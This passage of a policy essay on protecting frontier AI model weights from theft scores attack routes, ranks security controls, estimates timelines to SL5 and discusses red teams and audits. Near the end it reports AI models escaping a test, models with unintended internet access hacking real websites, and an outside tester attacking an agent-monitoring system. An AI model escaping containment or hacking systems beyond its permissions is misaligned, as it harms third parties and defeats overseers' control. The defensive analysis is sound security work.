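| Unpatched flaw in a laptop | 4 / 5 / 5 | Blocks OC3, slows OC4–5 | Slows all | Blocks OC3, slows OC4–5 | Slows all | Slows all |
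| Chain of zero-days into the serving machines | 2 / 4 / 5 | Nothing | Nothing | Slows all | Slows all | Nothing |
| Bribed employee | 4 / 4 / 5 | Nothing | Nothing | Blocks OC3, slows OC4–5 | Slows all | Blocks OC3, slows OC4–5 |
| Tampered software update | 4 / 5 / 5 | Nothing | Nothing | Slows all | Slows all | Nothing |
| Tampered hardware | 4 / 5 / 5 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Slows all | Nothing |
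| Physical entry to a data centre | 3 / 3 / 4 | Nothing | Nothing | Slows all | Nothing | Nothing |
| Compromised cloud host | 2 / 3 / 4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Some of these entries are debatable. Device checks only slow a state that has taken over an unpatched laptop, because the state's malware may be able to send the lab a false report of the laptop's condition. A gang that bribes one employee will usually fail if copying the weights requires a colleague's approval, but a state can also recruit that colleague. Production lockdown slows a burglar a little, because the start-up checks make it harder to restart a machine with different software. An egress limit doesn't stop a burglar who carries out a disk, or a dishonest host that runs the network equipment enforcing the limit.

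RAND's score for tampered hardware covers all outside services and equipment, so it may be too high for a gang. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought weak attackers would find hardware much harder to tamper with than open-source software.

### The ranking

| Control | Points against OC3 | Points against OC4 and OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Production lockdown | 4.5 | 3 |
| Egress limits | 3 | 3 |
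| Zero-trust access | 2 | 1 |
| Insider controls | 2 | 1.5 |
| Security keys | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Production lockdown scores highest against a gang and ties with egress limits against a state. It still leads against a gang no matter which one route is removed from the table. If each point is multiplied by the midpoint of RAND's probability range, so that likely routes count for more, production lockdown scores about 3.1 against a gang and egress limits score 2. Against a top-priority state operation, the same weighting puts egress limits slightly ahead, by 2.7 to 2.6.

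The ranking of egress limits is much less certain, because they slow a thief but don't block any of the routes. They would come last if slowing a thief were worth nothing. Their value depends on whether the lab notices the theft in time.

All these points assume that every copy of the weights is behind the controls. If a researcher has left a copy on an ordinary server, production lockdown, egress limits and two-party authorization don't protect it. RAND estimates that both classes of state operation have more than an 80% chance of benefiting from such a copy. Finding and deleting spare copies should therefore come before any of the five controls, even though it isn't one of the main parts of Google's rebuild.

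A reasonable order for a lab would be:

1. Delete spare copies, and reduce the number of people and programs that can read the rest.
2. Give all staff security keys and check their devices.
3. Lock down the weight store and the machines that serve the model.
4. Require a second person's approval for the few remaining requests to read the weights.
5. Limit outgoing data, and set alarms well below the limit.

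Keys and device checks score low but come early on this list because they are cheap and address the two routes that even a lone professional can usually exploit. Two-party authorization is easier to add once few people need the weights. A lab that can already measure its outgoing traffic could set a loose limit on it sooner and tighten it later.

Experts disagree about parts of this order. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. The interviewees also heatedly debated limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. In general, they agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones contributed most to security.

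Nobody can settle this from past thefts, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. The points can show large differences, such as the one between production lockdown and security keys, but a lab shouldn't rely on a difference of half a point.

The lab also has to choose which models to protect first. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for starting with internal models that are riskier than anything the lab has released. These include versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to behave badly or to be as dangerous as possible. It proposes protecting them at least well enough to stop an OC4 operation. Starting with these models would let a lab try out strict controls on a small group of staff, though it would help less if most researchers need the most dangerous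 model.

### What Google's four parts leave out

None of the four parts deals properly with tampered chips. Google checks the software a machine loads at start-up, but a chip altered in the factory could pass that check and still leak data. A lab would have to control where it buys hardware and inspect what arrives. RAND recommends security-minded purchasing at SL3 and audits of the code inside devices at SL4.

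They also do nothing about signals leaking from equipment. Computers give off radio waves and draw varying amounts of power as they work, and a skilled attacker nearby can sometimes reconstruct secrets from these signals. RAND scores this route 1 for gangs, 2 for standard state operations and 3 for top-priority ones, though its experts' opinions varied widely. In the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielding and similar physical measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. A lab can probably leave such measures until it has dealt with easier routes, unless it is designing a new building, since shielding is easier to include from the start.

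Two-party authorization limits what one coerced employee can take, but it doesn't protect anyone from coercion. A state could threaten both the person who asks for the weights and the person who approves the request. RAND scores extortion the same as bribery. At SL5, it recommends protecting executives and people who handle sensitive material, but a lab can offer threatened staff help long before it reaches that level.

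### How the order changes with the attacker

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk by Jeffrey, uses the hacking group Lapsus$ as an example of a non-state attacker. The group stole source code, information about graphics cards, and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees from Nvidia. It got in by deceiving people and then moved through the network, without using any zero-days. It also broke into Microsoft and the login company Okta.

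A lab facing a gang like this should finish steps 1 and 2 before spending much on anything else. Keys, device checks and a strict help desk would stop most of the tricks the gang relies on, and production lockdown would limit what it could do if it got in.

Security keys still block phishing by a top state service, but this is the only one of the table's 40 entries where a control blocks a state attacker, and the service has 28 other routes with a score of 4 or 5. The lab gains more from production lockdown and egress limits, which slow six routes each. It also has to work on the last three rows of the table, where Google's controls do little or nothing, by buying hardware more carefully, guarding data centres and using confidential computing to keep the weights from the host. These measures take longer to put in place, so a lab that expects such an attacker should start on them alongside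 step 1, even though most of the benefit will come later.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank work across all of AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft, better sharing of information about incidents, and rules for what AI agents may do.

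### Should detection come first?

There is a case for building detection and response before better prevention. A determined state will probably get in somewhere, and a lab that does not notice cannot disconnect the machines or learn how the intruder entered. Google found the Aurora attackers with tripwires it had just installed, before it rebuilt its other defences. Gekker and colleagues provide some support for this view, since their experts ranked incident response plans third in cost-effectiveness, though not in the top ten for importance.

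The weakness of this approach is that states are good at hiding their attacks. Jeffrey compared target lists in leaked records of the US National Security Agency with publicly known attacks, and found that most of the targets never became public. The victims may still have known, since companies often keep break-ins secret. But most sophisticated intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND, and even one year is too late when the target is model weights.

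Detection also helps little until copying is slow. Under Brown and colleagues' formula, if copying the weights takes one day, doubling the daily chance of detection from 5% to 10% lowers the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed only from 95% to 90%. If an egress limit stretches the copying to 18.5 days, the same doubling lowers that chance from 39% to 14%.

A lab should therefore build the two together. It needs basic logs, alarms and someone on call from the start, partly because the search for spare copies depends on those logs. More elaborate detection can wait until the weights are in a few places and an egress limit gives the security team time to act. Incident plans take little enough work that the lab can write them in the first month.

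### Why partial security is still worth having

Jeffrey argues that the five controls are worth the trouble even if they only slow a top state service, because advanced states can break into almost any target, but the expense forces them to choose. Each time they use a zero-day, they risk someone noticing it and fixing the flaw, and a replacement can cost millions of dollars. A lab that forces an attacker to use three zero-days instead of one makes itself a less attractive target.

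One reason to discount this argument, according to RAND's researchers, is that a state that has already built its tools and recruited its hackers pays little extra to use them again, so the price of a zero-day overstates what an attack costs. Using a tool risks losing it, but a state may accept that risk for something as valuable as frontier weights. Jeffrey expects the top states to give the leading AI companies high priority, and thinks the companies need SL5. Extra cost will probably deter states that have hundreds of other targets, but not the one or two that want the weights most.

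Partial security also reduces the number of possible thieves. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If better security stops eight of them but doesn't affect the other two, the chance falls to 19%. The remaining two would probably be states, which have a reason to keep the weights to themselves, whereas a gang might sell them to anyone.

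Delaying a theft also has some value. If production lockdown and egress limits force a state to spend an extra year on the theft, the state may get a model that the lab has already replaced. That would give the state less of an advantage, and the lab and its government would have had a year to prepare.

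## Estimating how long it takes

Google's papers are the best evidence of how long a lab would need to adopt Google's security model, although they give much better dates for the work on staff access than for the work on production systems.

### How long Google took

Google began BeyondCorp in 2010, according to *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN, improve security* (Saltonstall, 2017). It first put a certificate on every device and rebuilt its office networks to require that certificate before a device could connect. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) says this took years. It took several more years before Google could use the trust tiers from its device inventory to decide which network a device joined.

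Google also set up a new office network that gave no direct access to its servers, and moved laptops onto it gradually. Software on each laptop recorded any traffic that the new network would have blocked, and Google moved the laptop once there was none. After putting its web applications behind the access proxy, Google moved more than half of its devices this way within a year.

The last part of the migration was the slowest. Some design programs opened files directly from a file server, and some tools for finance and building security couldn't work through a proxy. Google let the people who used them stay on the old network. *BeyondCorp and Long Tail Zero Trust* describes how management then lost interest, work on the difficult cases ran short of money, and Google turned off the software that identified those cases. The number of exempted users grew, with thousands in some groups. In 2020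 and 2021 Google moved many of them to its ordinary VPN as a stopgap. It has not reported replacing the last of these connections, so BeyondCorp took at least 11 years.

Security keys took less time. Lang and colleagues describe a two-year deployment that began inside Google, and the company made keys compulsory in 2017.

Google has published the order in which it built its production controls, but not when it started each one. It built service identities first because the later checks depended on them. Google published its account of binary authorization in December 2019 (Google, 2019), and Czapiński and Wolafka presented Zero Touch Prod the same year. Both systems were therefore in use within about ten years of Aurora, but they may have taken much less time to build.

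The security chips have clearer dates. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) says the company began shipping devices with third-party security chips in 2009. By 2014 it had decided it needed its own design, partly because suppliers gave it little or no access to their source code. That design, Titan, followed in 2017. In 2018 Google and several partners started OpenTitan, a security chip with a public design. It reached customers in Chromebook laptops in March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026).

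### Which of those years a lab can skip

Google's time went into four kinds of work, and a lab would have to repeat only some of it.

| Kind of work | What Google did | What a lab can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Designed the access proxy, security keys and code checks | Nearly all of it |
| Moving old systems | Found and replaced programs that relied on the old network | Most of it in the office, little of it in research |
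| Designing hardware | Spent about three years getting from the decision to Titan, and more than seven on OpenTitan | All of it, if the lab accepts its cloud hosts' chips |
| Winning staff over | Trained support staff, warned users, found someone responsible in each product group | Very little |

A young lab has few old office programs, but its research tools may cause the same trouble. *BeyondCorp and Long Tail Zero Trust* warns that when everyone on a network has broad access, people and systems come to depend on it. A lab's research scripts, written over years, may rely on opening weight files directly, and nobody sells replacements for them.

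Staff also have to accept the new rules. Google's success in making binary authorization compulsory across the company depended most on finding people in each product group to lead the change. Google first asked for volunteers among teams that would benefit immediately. Most of its teams already used the same systems to store, review, build and run code, which is an advantage that a lab may lack.

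BeyondCorp caused little disruption. Peck and colleagues report that it initially accounted for 0.8% of the issues Google's support staff handled, and later for 0.3%. Restricting access to weights is more disruptive, because researchers who can no longer open them have to work differently, while office workers barely notice when their bug tracker moves behind a proxy.

### Why a few years might be enough

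A lab can buy what Google had to invent, and it can also hire people who have used it. Jeffrey, a former member of Anthropic's security team, recalled that in 2022 the team had two people working part-time. By early 2024 it had a few dozen and planned to double again. Its leader, Jason Clinton, had long experience at Google. The acknowledgements of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* list another former Google employee at Anthropic, Jarrah Bloomfield.

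These people know which parts of Google's system caused trouble and which exceptions to refuse. But they can't bring Google's internal code, and much of it would be useless outside Borg anyway. Hiring them probably saves a lab more time designing the system than building it.

A lab's smaller size helps too. Google couldn't approve exceptions by hand for its huge workforce, so it let full-time employees grant themselves exceptions from a list. A security team at a lab of 3,000 can talk to everyone who asks for an exception.

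AI may also speed up the engineering. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its own safeguards against biological weapons, and compared it with outsiders competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months. It tested safeguards against misuse rather than weight security, but finding flaws in one's own defences is a large part of both kinds of work.

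### Why it might take longer

A lab may double in size while the work is under way. This is a serious problem only if new people and machines start under the old rules. That happened at Google, which at first put each new laptop on the old network until its software had examined the laptop's traffic, and only later made the new network the default. Suppose a lab of 3,000 grows by half each year and gives every newcomer a security key, a checked laptop and no direct access to weights. After two years it has 6,750 employees, of whom at most 3,000 have worked under the old rules. If its computing power doubles every year, the original machines provide a quarter of the total by then.

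Labs also value research speed, so managers will be tempted to side with researchers whenever a control delays a training run. Tishbi and colleagues advise companies to get executives' support early and keep confirming it. Aurora presumably made that support easier to get at Google. OpenAI accepted long delays to its research in 2026, but only after its models had escaped a test. A lab that has had no such incident may not keep up the effort for three years, and there is no good technical solution to this problem.

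Google had far more money and security staff than a young lab has. Money is probably not the main limit for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but a shortage of skilled people may be. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its research on extreme security by four and a half months to put the resources into more ordinary improvements.

Hardware and buildings take years, no matter how many people a lab hires. A lab that only wants to copy Google's design can avoid most of this delay by renting machines that already have start-up checks, but a lab that wants to stop a state from stealing its weights can't avoid it.

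### A schedule for an imagined lab

Consider a lab with 3,000 employees that keeps its weights with three cloud hosts. The durations in the table are illustrative estimates, and they rest on these assumptions:

- The lab already reviews its code and keeps it in one system, but has none of Google's other controls.
- About 100 engineers work on the project full-time, and executives support it throughout.
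- New employees and machines start under the new rules.
- Sixty research teams use the weight files. Ten groups of engineers rebuild their tools, taking two months per team in the low estimate and four in the high one.
- The lab designs no chips and builds no data centres.

| Step | Can start after | Duration in months, low–high | Finished by month, low–high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List devices, applications and copies of the weights | The project begins | 2–6 | 2–6 |
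| 2. Issue security keys and turn off weaker logins | The project begins | 3–9 | 3–9 |
| 3. Check devices and put most applications behind a proxy | Step 1 | 6–15 | 8–21 |
| 4. Remove the remaining exceptions | Step 3 | 6–12 | 14–33 |
| 5. Delete spare copies and set up a central weight store on each cloud | Step 1 | 6–12 | 8–18 |
| 6. Limit outgoing data and set alarms | Step 5 | 3–9 | 11–27 |
| 7. Allow only signed code on the serving machines | Step 5 | 6–12 | 14–30 |
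| 8. Move research to narrow interfaces and sandboxes | Step 5 | 12–24 | 20–42 |
| 9. Require two people for all remaining access and close the old routes | Step 8 | 3–6 | 23–48 |

The whole project takes about two to four years. Research determines the end date, because step 8 is the longest and step 9 has to wait for it. The lab finishes everything outside research in 14 to 33 months. It could announce at that point that it had Google's controls, even though dozens of research teams could still open the weights directly.

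If setting up the weight store on the first of three clouds takes half the time in step 5, and each of the other two takes a quarter, a lab that kept its weights on one cloud would finish three to six months sooner.

Faster engineering would shorten only part of the project, because much of the time goes into deciding who needs access to what, persuading teams and testing changes on live work. If engineering takes half the time on each step and AI makes it twice as fast, the total falls by a quarter, to between 17 and 36 months. Even if AI made the engineering instantaneous, the project would still take one to two years.

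The high estimate also assumes that executives keep supporting the project. If they stop once the easy parts are done, as Google's did, steps 4 and 8 may never finish.

Real labs have already done some of this work. Anthropic has security keys, egress limits and two-party authorization for weights, so it has less left to do than the imagined lab. Estimating when it could finish requires knowing how much of its research still uses weight files directly, which it has not disclosed.

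### How long state-proof security would take

A lab that completed this schedule would have roughly Google's design, which is not enough to stop a top-priority state operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes measures that might be enough. Lisa Thiergart and five co-authors wrote the first draft, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with the labs' security staff, government specialists and data-centre companies. The draft's contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

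The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The six months cover only the switch. The buildings, chips and trained staff would have to be ready beforehand, so the draft concentrates on whatever takes longest to prepare:

- **Networks.** Model development takes place on a network with no outside connection. Within it, separate enclaves hold the weights, and a physical limit restricts how fast data can leave them. Anything larger than the limit allows has to travel on encrypted disks.
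- **Buildings.** The rooms follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence, with shielding against leaking radio signals and double doors that admit people in a controlled way.
- **Chips.** AI chips keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine or tampers with the hardware.
- **People.** Only staff with the highest of five levels of vetting can enter unescorted, and at least two of them have to be present.

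Chips seem likely to determine the end date. According to the draft, today's AI chips don't meet the requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on a separate processor to keep the rest of the machine out of its memory, and chipmakers generally don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. A lab has to ask for new features while the chipmaker is still planning the chip, and those features then take years to develop.

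Suppose that suitable chips take three to five years from January 2027, and that the imagined lab prepares its buildings and staff in the meantime. If the switch then takes six months, the lab reaches SL5 between mid-2030 and mid-2032, later than the task force's target. Three years is how long Google took from deciding to design its own security chip to introducing Titan, which is much simpler than an AI accelerator. The target is more realistic if chip makers have already started on these features. The draft also suggests avoiding the need for new chips by running only programs that the lab has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This might save years but would make the lab's software harder to write.

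Construction time doesn't account for all the obstacles. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough. It also leaves open how to screen outside data reliably for material designed to sabotage a model, which is an unsolved research problem. More money might not settle either question by 2029.

RAND expects SL5 to need government help, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly suggests that companies may need advice and support from their country's intelligence and security agencies, especially at the top of SL4 and at SL5. Governments have long experience of vetting staff and shielding buildings, and know things about foreign spies that companies cannot find out.

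*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who also led RAND's report on model weights, proposes providing such help through a US national programme lasting two or three years and coordinated from the White House. Defence research agencies would develop safer software and tamper-resistant hardware. Other agencies would help to screen staff, map the supply chain and share intelligence about threats.

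The programme would also build secure data centres. The government would first pay for small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. The full-scale sites would probably not be ready within the two or three years, because the pilots must succeed first. The pilots might be more useful in the short term. Nevo suggests using them as emergency shelters for a model found after training to need SL5.

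Nevo argues that companies will not do enough on their own. They bear only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. This is a good reason for public money or common rules, though it doesn't show that a government programme would be quick. Several agencies, the labs and the chip makers would have to agree on designs, and the programme would need funding from the start.

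### What Anthropic has promised and done

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is useful evidence about how quickly a lab improves its security, because it gives dates and records changes to them. The public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers.

In April 2026 Anthropic met its first security goal by choosing two ambitious research projects, one of which was a mock-up of an isolated research environment. It moved the mock-up's deadline from May to the end of September, and in October said it had broadly met the project's goal. It had built prototypes, listed the controls it would need and started putting them into production. It had not focused on the physical security that such an environment would require, so the project tested how people would work there more than how well it would be protected.

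The other project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live service, and now cryptographically signs all its internal token traffic. Through the signing, it has found one rare, harmless error. The project mainly protects against someone secretly swapping or altering a model, and would not by itself stop anyone from copying the weights.

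Anthropic's largest security goal, "leveling up across the board", is to make a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It hasn't published the list, so outsiders will have to rely on its own account of whether it succeeds. Anthropic kept the same deadline when it added goals for data centres and machines in October.

By January 2027 the company also aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff, intruders or other AI systems. If this works, it might catch slow copying like Linwei Ding's.

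Anthropic has therefore met its early security goals, one of them late, but those goals were to start projects and build prototypes. It has not yet met the goal that would do the most to harden its real systems.

### Whether the work will finish in time

The task force wants SL5 mainly to protect a lab that is close to automating AI research. A thief who stole that lab's model would have one that can help build its successors. The table compares forecasts of when such models will arrive with the dates for security.

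| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, according to Anthropic | As soon as early 2027 |
| Anthropic's target for its main security improvements | July 2027 |
| OpenAI expects automated AI researchers, according to the SL5 draft | By 2028 |
| The imagined lab finishes copying Google's design, if it starts in January 2027 | Late 2028 to the end of 2030 |
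| The SL5 Task Force's target | 2028 or 2029 |
| The imagined lab reaches SL5 | Mid-2030 to mid-2032 |

Jeffrey said RAND thought some of the research for SL5 might take as long as five years, though he had no informed view of whether that estimate was right. Five years from 2024 is 2029, close to the task force's date.

If the forecasts are right, AI systems that automate research will probably arrive before security that can protect them from a determined state. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time such systems exist, but its main security goal is due several months after the earliest date it gives for them. It also had doubts about isolated networks for the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. The forecasts could be too early, and companies that sell AI have a reason to predict fast progress. But a lab still shouldn't assume they are wrong when it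 plans its security, because it can't finish a building or a chip faster at the last minute.

The defences also have to stop stronger attackers than they would have faced in 2024. Anthropic says it has seen coordinated, sophisticated attempts to use its models for espionage. Attackers can now exploit some newly discovered flaws within hours, and a group with good AI tools may be able to do what once took a much larger group. If a lab takes four years to reach the level of security it needed at the start, criminal gangs could by then have some of the abilities of states.

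Nevo expects attackers to benefit from AI sooner than defenders. An attacker can try a new tool immediately, whereas a company has to evaluate and approve it, then install it on systems that must keep working. This delay is shorter at an AI lab than at most companies because the lab gets the newest models first. It can also use those models to find flaws in its own systems before releasing the models. Early access helps less against bribery or tampered chips, which do not depend on flaws in the lab's software.

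A lab that can't secure everything in time could reduce what it has to secure by keeping its most capable model at a single strongly protected site, letting a small team use it there, and delaying its release to customers. The draft predicts that frontier models will earn more by doing research inside the lab than by serving the public, which would make this approach less costly than it is now.

### What it would cost in progress

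The evidence mostly suggests that the controls Google built don't slow AI development too much, though many researchers would object that they do. Peck and colleagues roughly estimate that BeyondCorp's productivity gains easily outweighed its cost, because staff could work from anywhere without a VPN. Czapiński and Wolafka found a similar benefit from avoiding outages. Neither estimate covers researchers who need to handle weights, but a lab has no good reason to delay keys, device checks or locked-down serving machines for the sake of progress.

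The objection is much stronger against SL5. Under the draft, nobody can write and run code interactively inside an enclave that holds the weights. All code has to pass tests and be signed first. Experiments that don't need the weights, including those that AI models design, can run outside the enclaves with fewer restrictions. But training a single model at several sites might become impossible, because the sites would exchange data too slowly. The draft suggests sending updates between sites on disks once a day, but calls the idea speculative.

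Figures for the total cost are scarce. In 2024 Jeffrey guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said the estimate was not well calibrated. Suppose this spending cut the lab's computing power by a third. The lab would then need methods 1.5 times as efficient to train the same model. If better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, the lab would fall behind by 8 × log₂ 1.5, or about 4.7 months. The delay could be longer because researchers would also work more slowly under the new rules, or shorter if methods now improve faster.

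A delay of 4.7 months matters a great deal in a close race. If a lab leads its nearest rival by nine months and a theft would erase the whole lead, the delay helps the lab's competitive position only if the added security lowers the chance of theft by more than 52 percentage points. A lab that considers only its lead might reasonably refuse the delay. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do to everyone else with the model, which is the main reason for governments to share the cost or impose the same rules on every lab.

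Nevo and the task force also propose building the means of reaching SL5 now but switching it on only when a model requires it. The lab would pay for buildings and hardware early, while its researchers kept working normally until the switch. This costs less than running at SL5 for years and avoids the delay of starting from nothing. But Google spent years simulating its new network and correcting mistakes before it could move most of its staff without disrupting their work. A lab that first tried to work at SL5 during an emergency would have to deal with such problems then, so it should regularly run some real research in the secure environment beforehand. If Anthropic publishes measurements from its prototypes, they could show how much slower that research is.

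## Testing whether the defences would stop a state attacker

A lab could finish every step of such a schedule and still leave the weights exposed, because the listed controls wouldn't cover a copy that everyone had forgotten. To find out whether the controls work together, someone has to attack them, inspect them, or study how they have failed before.

### Attack exercises inside the lab

In a red-team exercise, testers imitate an attacker while the security staff try to catch them. A lab can run these exercises often with its own employees, who already know the systems. It could put a dummy file as large as the real weights into the weight store, tell only a few executives, and ask the red team to copy the file to a machine outside the lab.

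The lab should record how long each stage of the test takes. Under a cap of 10 megabits a second, a 2-terabyte file compressed 16-fold takes about 28 hours to copy out. If the alarms alert the security team only on the third day, the attacker already has the whole file.

A lab's red team can't bribe real employees or spend millions of dollars on zero-days, so the lab should give it the access a state could gain by those means. One exercise might start with control of a researcher's laptop, and another with the help of someone who can request the weights. If the testers still fail, the lab has evidence that its remaining defences hold, but it hasn't learned how hard it would be to take over the laptop or recruit the insider.

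In-house testers tend to share the assumptions of the people who built the system, and they may report to the managers whose work they are criticising.

### Outside testers

In October 2024 Anthropic planned to work with outside specialists and to simulate insider attacks, attacks through the software supply chain, and break-ins at its buildings. These plans were not binding, and the company does not appear to have published any results.

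Anthropic has published some information about a narrower test, in which an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Anthropic said none was as severe as those it already knew of. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first reassured by this, then decided it was bad news because it means the company knew of worse vulnerabilities. The test did not cover theft of weights, but it shows that an outsider can find new vulnerabilities within weeks.

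However, a short test involves far less effort than a state can put into an attack. RAND's OC4 class allows for 100 people working for a year, or about 25,000 person-days. NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute took 100 person-days, or 1/250 of that. Giving testers detailed documents and access to the network from the start can make up part of the difference.

A few tests in which the testers fail are also weak evidence that the defences work. Suppose the testers have the same independent chance of success, *p*, in each test. If they fail three times out of three, *p* could still be as high as 63%, because three failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time at that rate. Showing with the same confidence that *p* is below 10% would take 29 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers about as good as the testers.

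A successful break-in is much more informative than a failed one, because a single success proves that a route exists. Labs should therefore use these tests mainly to find weaknesses, and be suspicious of testers who never find any.

Test results also go out of date. Anthropic writes in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. A lab that stopped a skilled team in a test may face much better equipped amateurs within a year, and it will probably have added new data centres by then.

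### Audits against a list

An auditor compares the lab's systems with a list of required controls. A pass is evidence that those controls were working on the sampled systems at the time of the audit, but it can't establish that the controls on the list are enough to stop a state. RAND did not intend its lists of measures as a compliance regime, and the SL5 standard is still a draft, so an auditor would first have to decide what to check.

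Companies often misjudge their own security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined how other American industries enforce security rules. The US health department at first relied mostly on healthcare companies' own assessments of their protections for patient records. When it began auditing a sample of the companies, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department had also let contractors vouch for their own security, and a 2019 audit found failings including missing multifactor authentication.

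Independent checks can fail too. Companies that handle payment cards use automated scanners to show they meet the industry's standard. Researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may complete the prescribed steps and assume they are secure.

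Anthropic has arranged some outside checks, but they do not test its weight security. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it promises a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures, but this review will not judge whether the measures work. The policy also provides for outside experts to read fuller versions of its risk reports and publish their comments. Those experts need experience in evaluating dangerous abilities and tendencies in AI models, which is a different skill from breaking into a network.

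Anthropic has to arrange such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for one at other times, but thezvi notes that it did not ask for one for the August report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the transparency the reports add but finds that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

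An audit is still worth having because it can catch missing basics that a red team doesn't exploit. It can also produce figures that are hard to dispute, such as how many accounts can read the weights, how many copies exist, and how many exceptions are past their expiry date. If an auditor reported these figures every six months, outsiders could at least see whether they were falling.

### Government testers

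Government red teams can use classified intelligence about how other states break in. Mitch and colleagues cite a Defense Department programme that works with intelligence agencies to make its simulated attacks more realistic. Government teams can also test for longer. A team from the cybersecurity agency CISA spent eight months on one federal agency, testing its defences on nearly 200 days. Such long campaigns can uncover weaknesses that the shorter tests typical of private firms miss.

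If a team like this had a year, classified knowledge and permission to approach employees, and still could not copy a dummy weight file, that would be the best available evidence that the lab could stop a standard state operation. It would be weaker evidence that the lab could stop a top-priority one, because the testers can imitate only the methods their own intelligence agencies have discovered, and an agency may not want to risk its most valuable tools on a private company's network.

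The test would also have to include the cloud hosts. If Amazon, Google or Microsoft refused to give government testers access to the machines, the result would cover only the lab's part of the system.

Intelligence agencies can help before any test by telling labs which states are targeting them. One person in the industry complained to Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical detail that companies can get themselves. Executives would gain more from an assessment of who is targeting the company and how badly they want its models, because it would help executives decide how much to spend on security.

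### Why the absence of known theft proves little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights, but how reassuring this is depends on how likely a victim would be to discover a theft. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state has copied a lab's weights, and a 20% chance that the lab would have discovered such a theft by now. If the lab has discovered none, the chance that its weights were copied falls only to about 26%. If the lab had a 90% chance of discovering a theft, it would fall to about 4%.

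Anthropic's recent record suggests that a lab can miss unauthorised access to its models. Its August report explains more fully what was probably the Mythos Preview case in April. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them, but nobody took weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and then contained it within 90 minutes.

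In another case, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Thezvi points out that Anthropic found this only through a large review of past activity, which events at OpenAI had prompted.

The third case lasted longest, from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting switched off the filters against biological weapons for all traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors, whose workers rate and correct the models' answers. The same setting stopped the company from recording what the filters would have flagged, which made the fault harder to detect.

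None of these three incidents was a theft of weights, and Anthropic presumably watches its weight store more closely than its vendors' traffic. But two of them were discovered because of something outside the company, and a state that had stolen weights would try to leave no such clue.

A company that looks harder for incidents or discloses more of them will have a longer list, so Anthropic's record doesn't show that it is less secure than labs that report fewer. An incident record is more useful if it includes how the company found each problem and how long it had lasted. If a lab's own alarms caught most incidents within hours, its failure to find a theft would be much stronger evidence that none had happened.

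### Which attackers the labs say they can stop

Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026. According to the security blogger's review, the company designed its protection of weights to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. As in February, it excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-days from that aim, and it says that no frontier developer, itself included, is secure against them.

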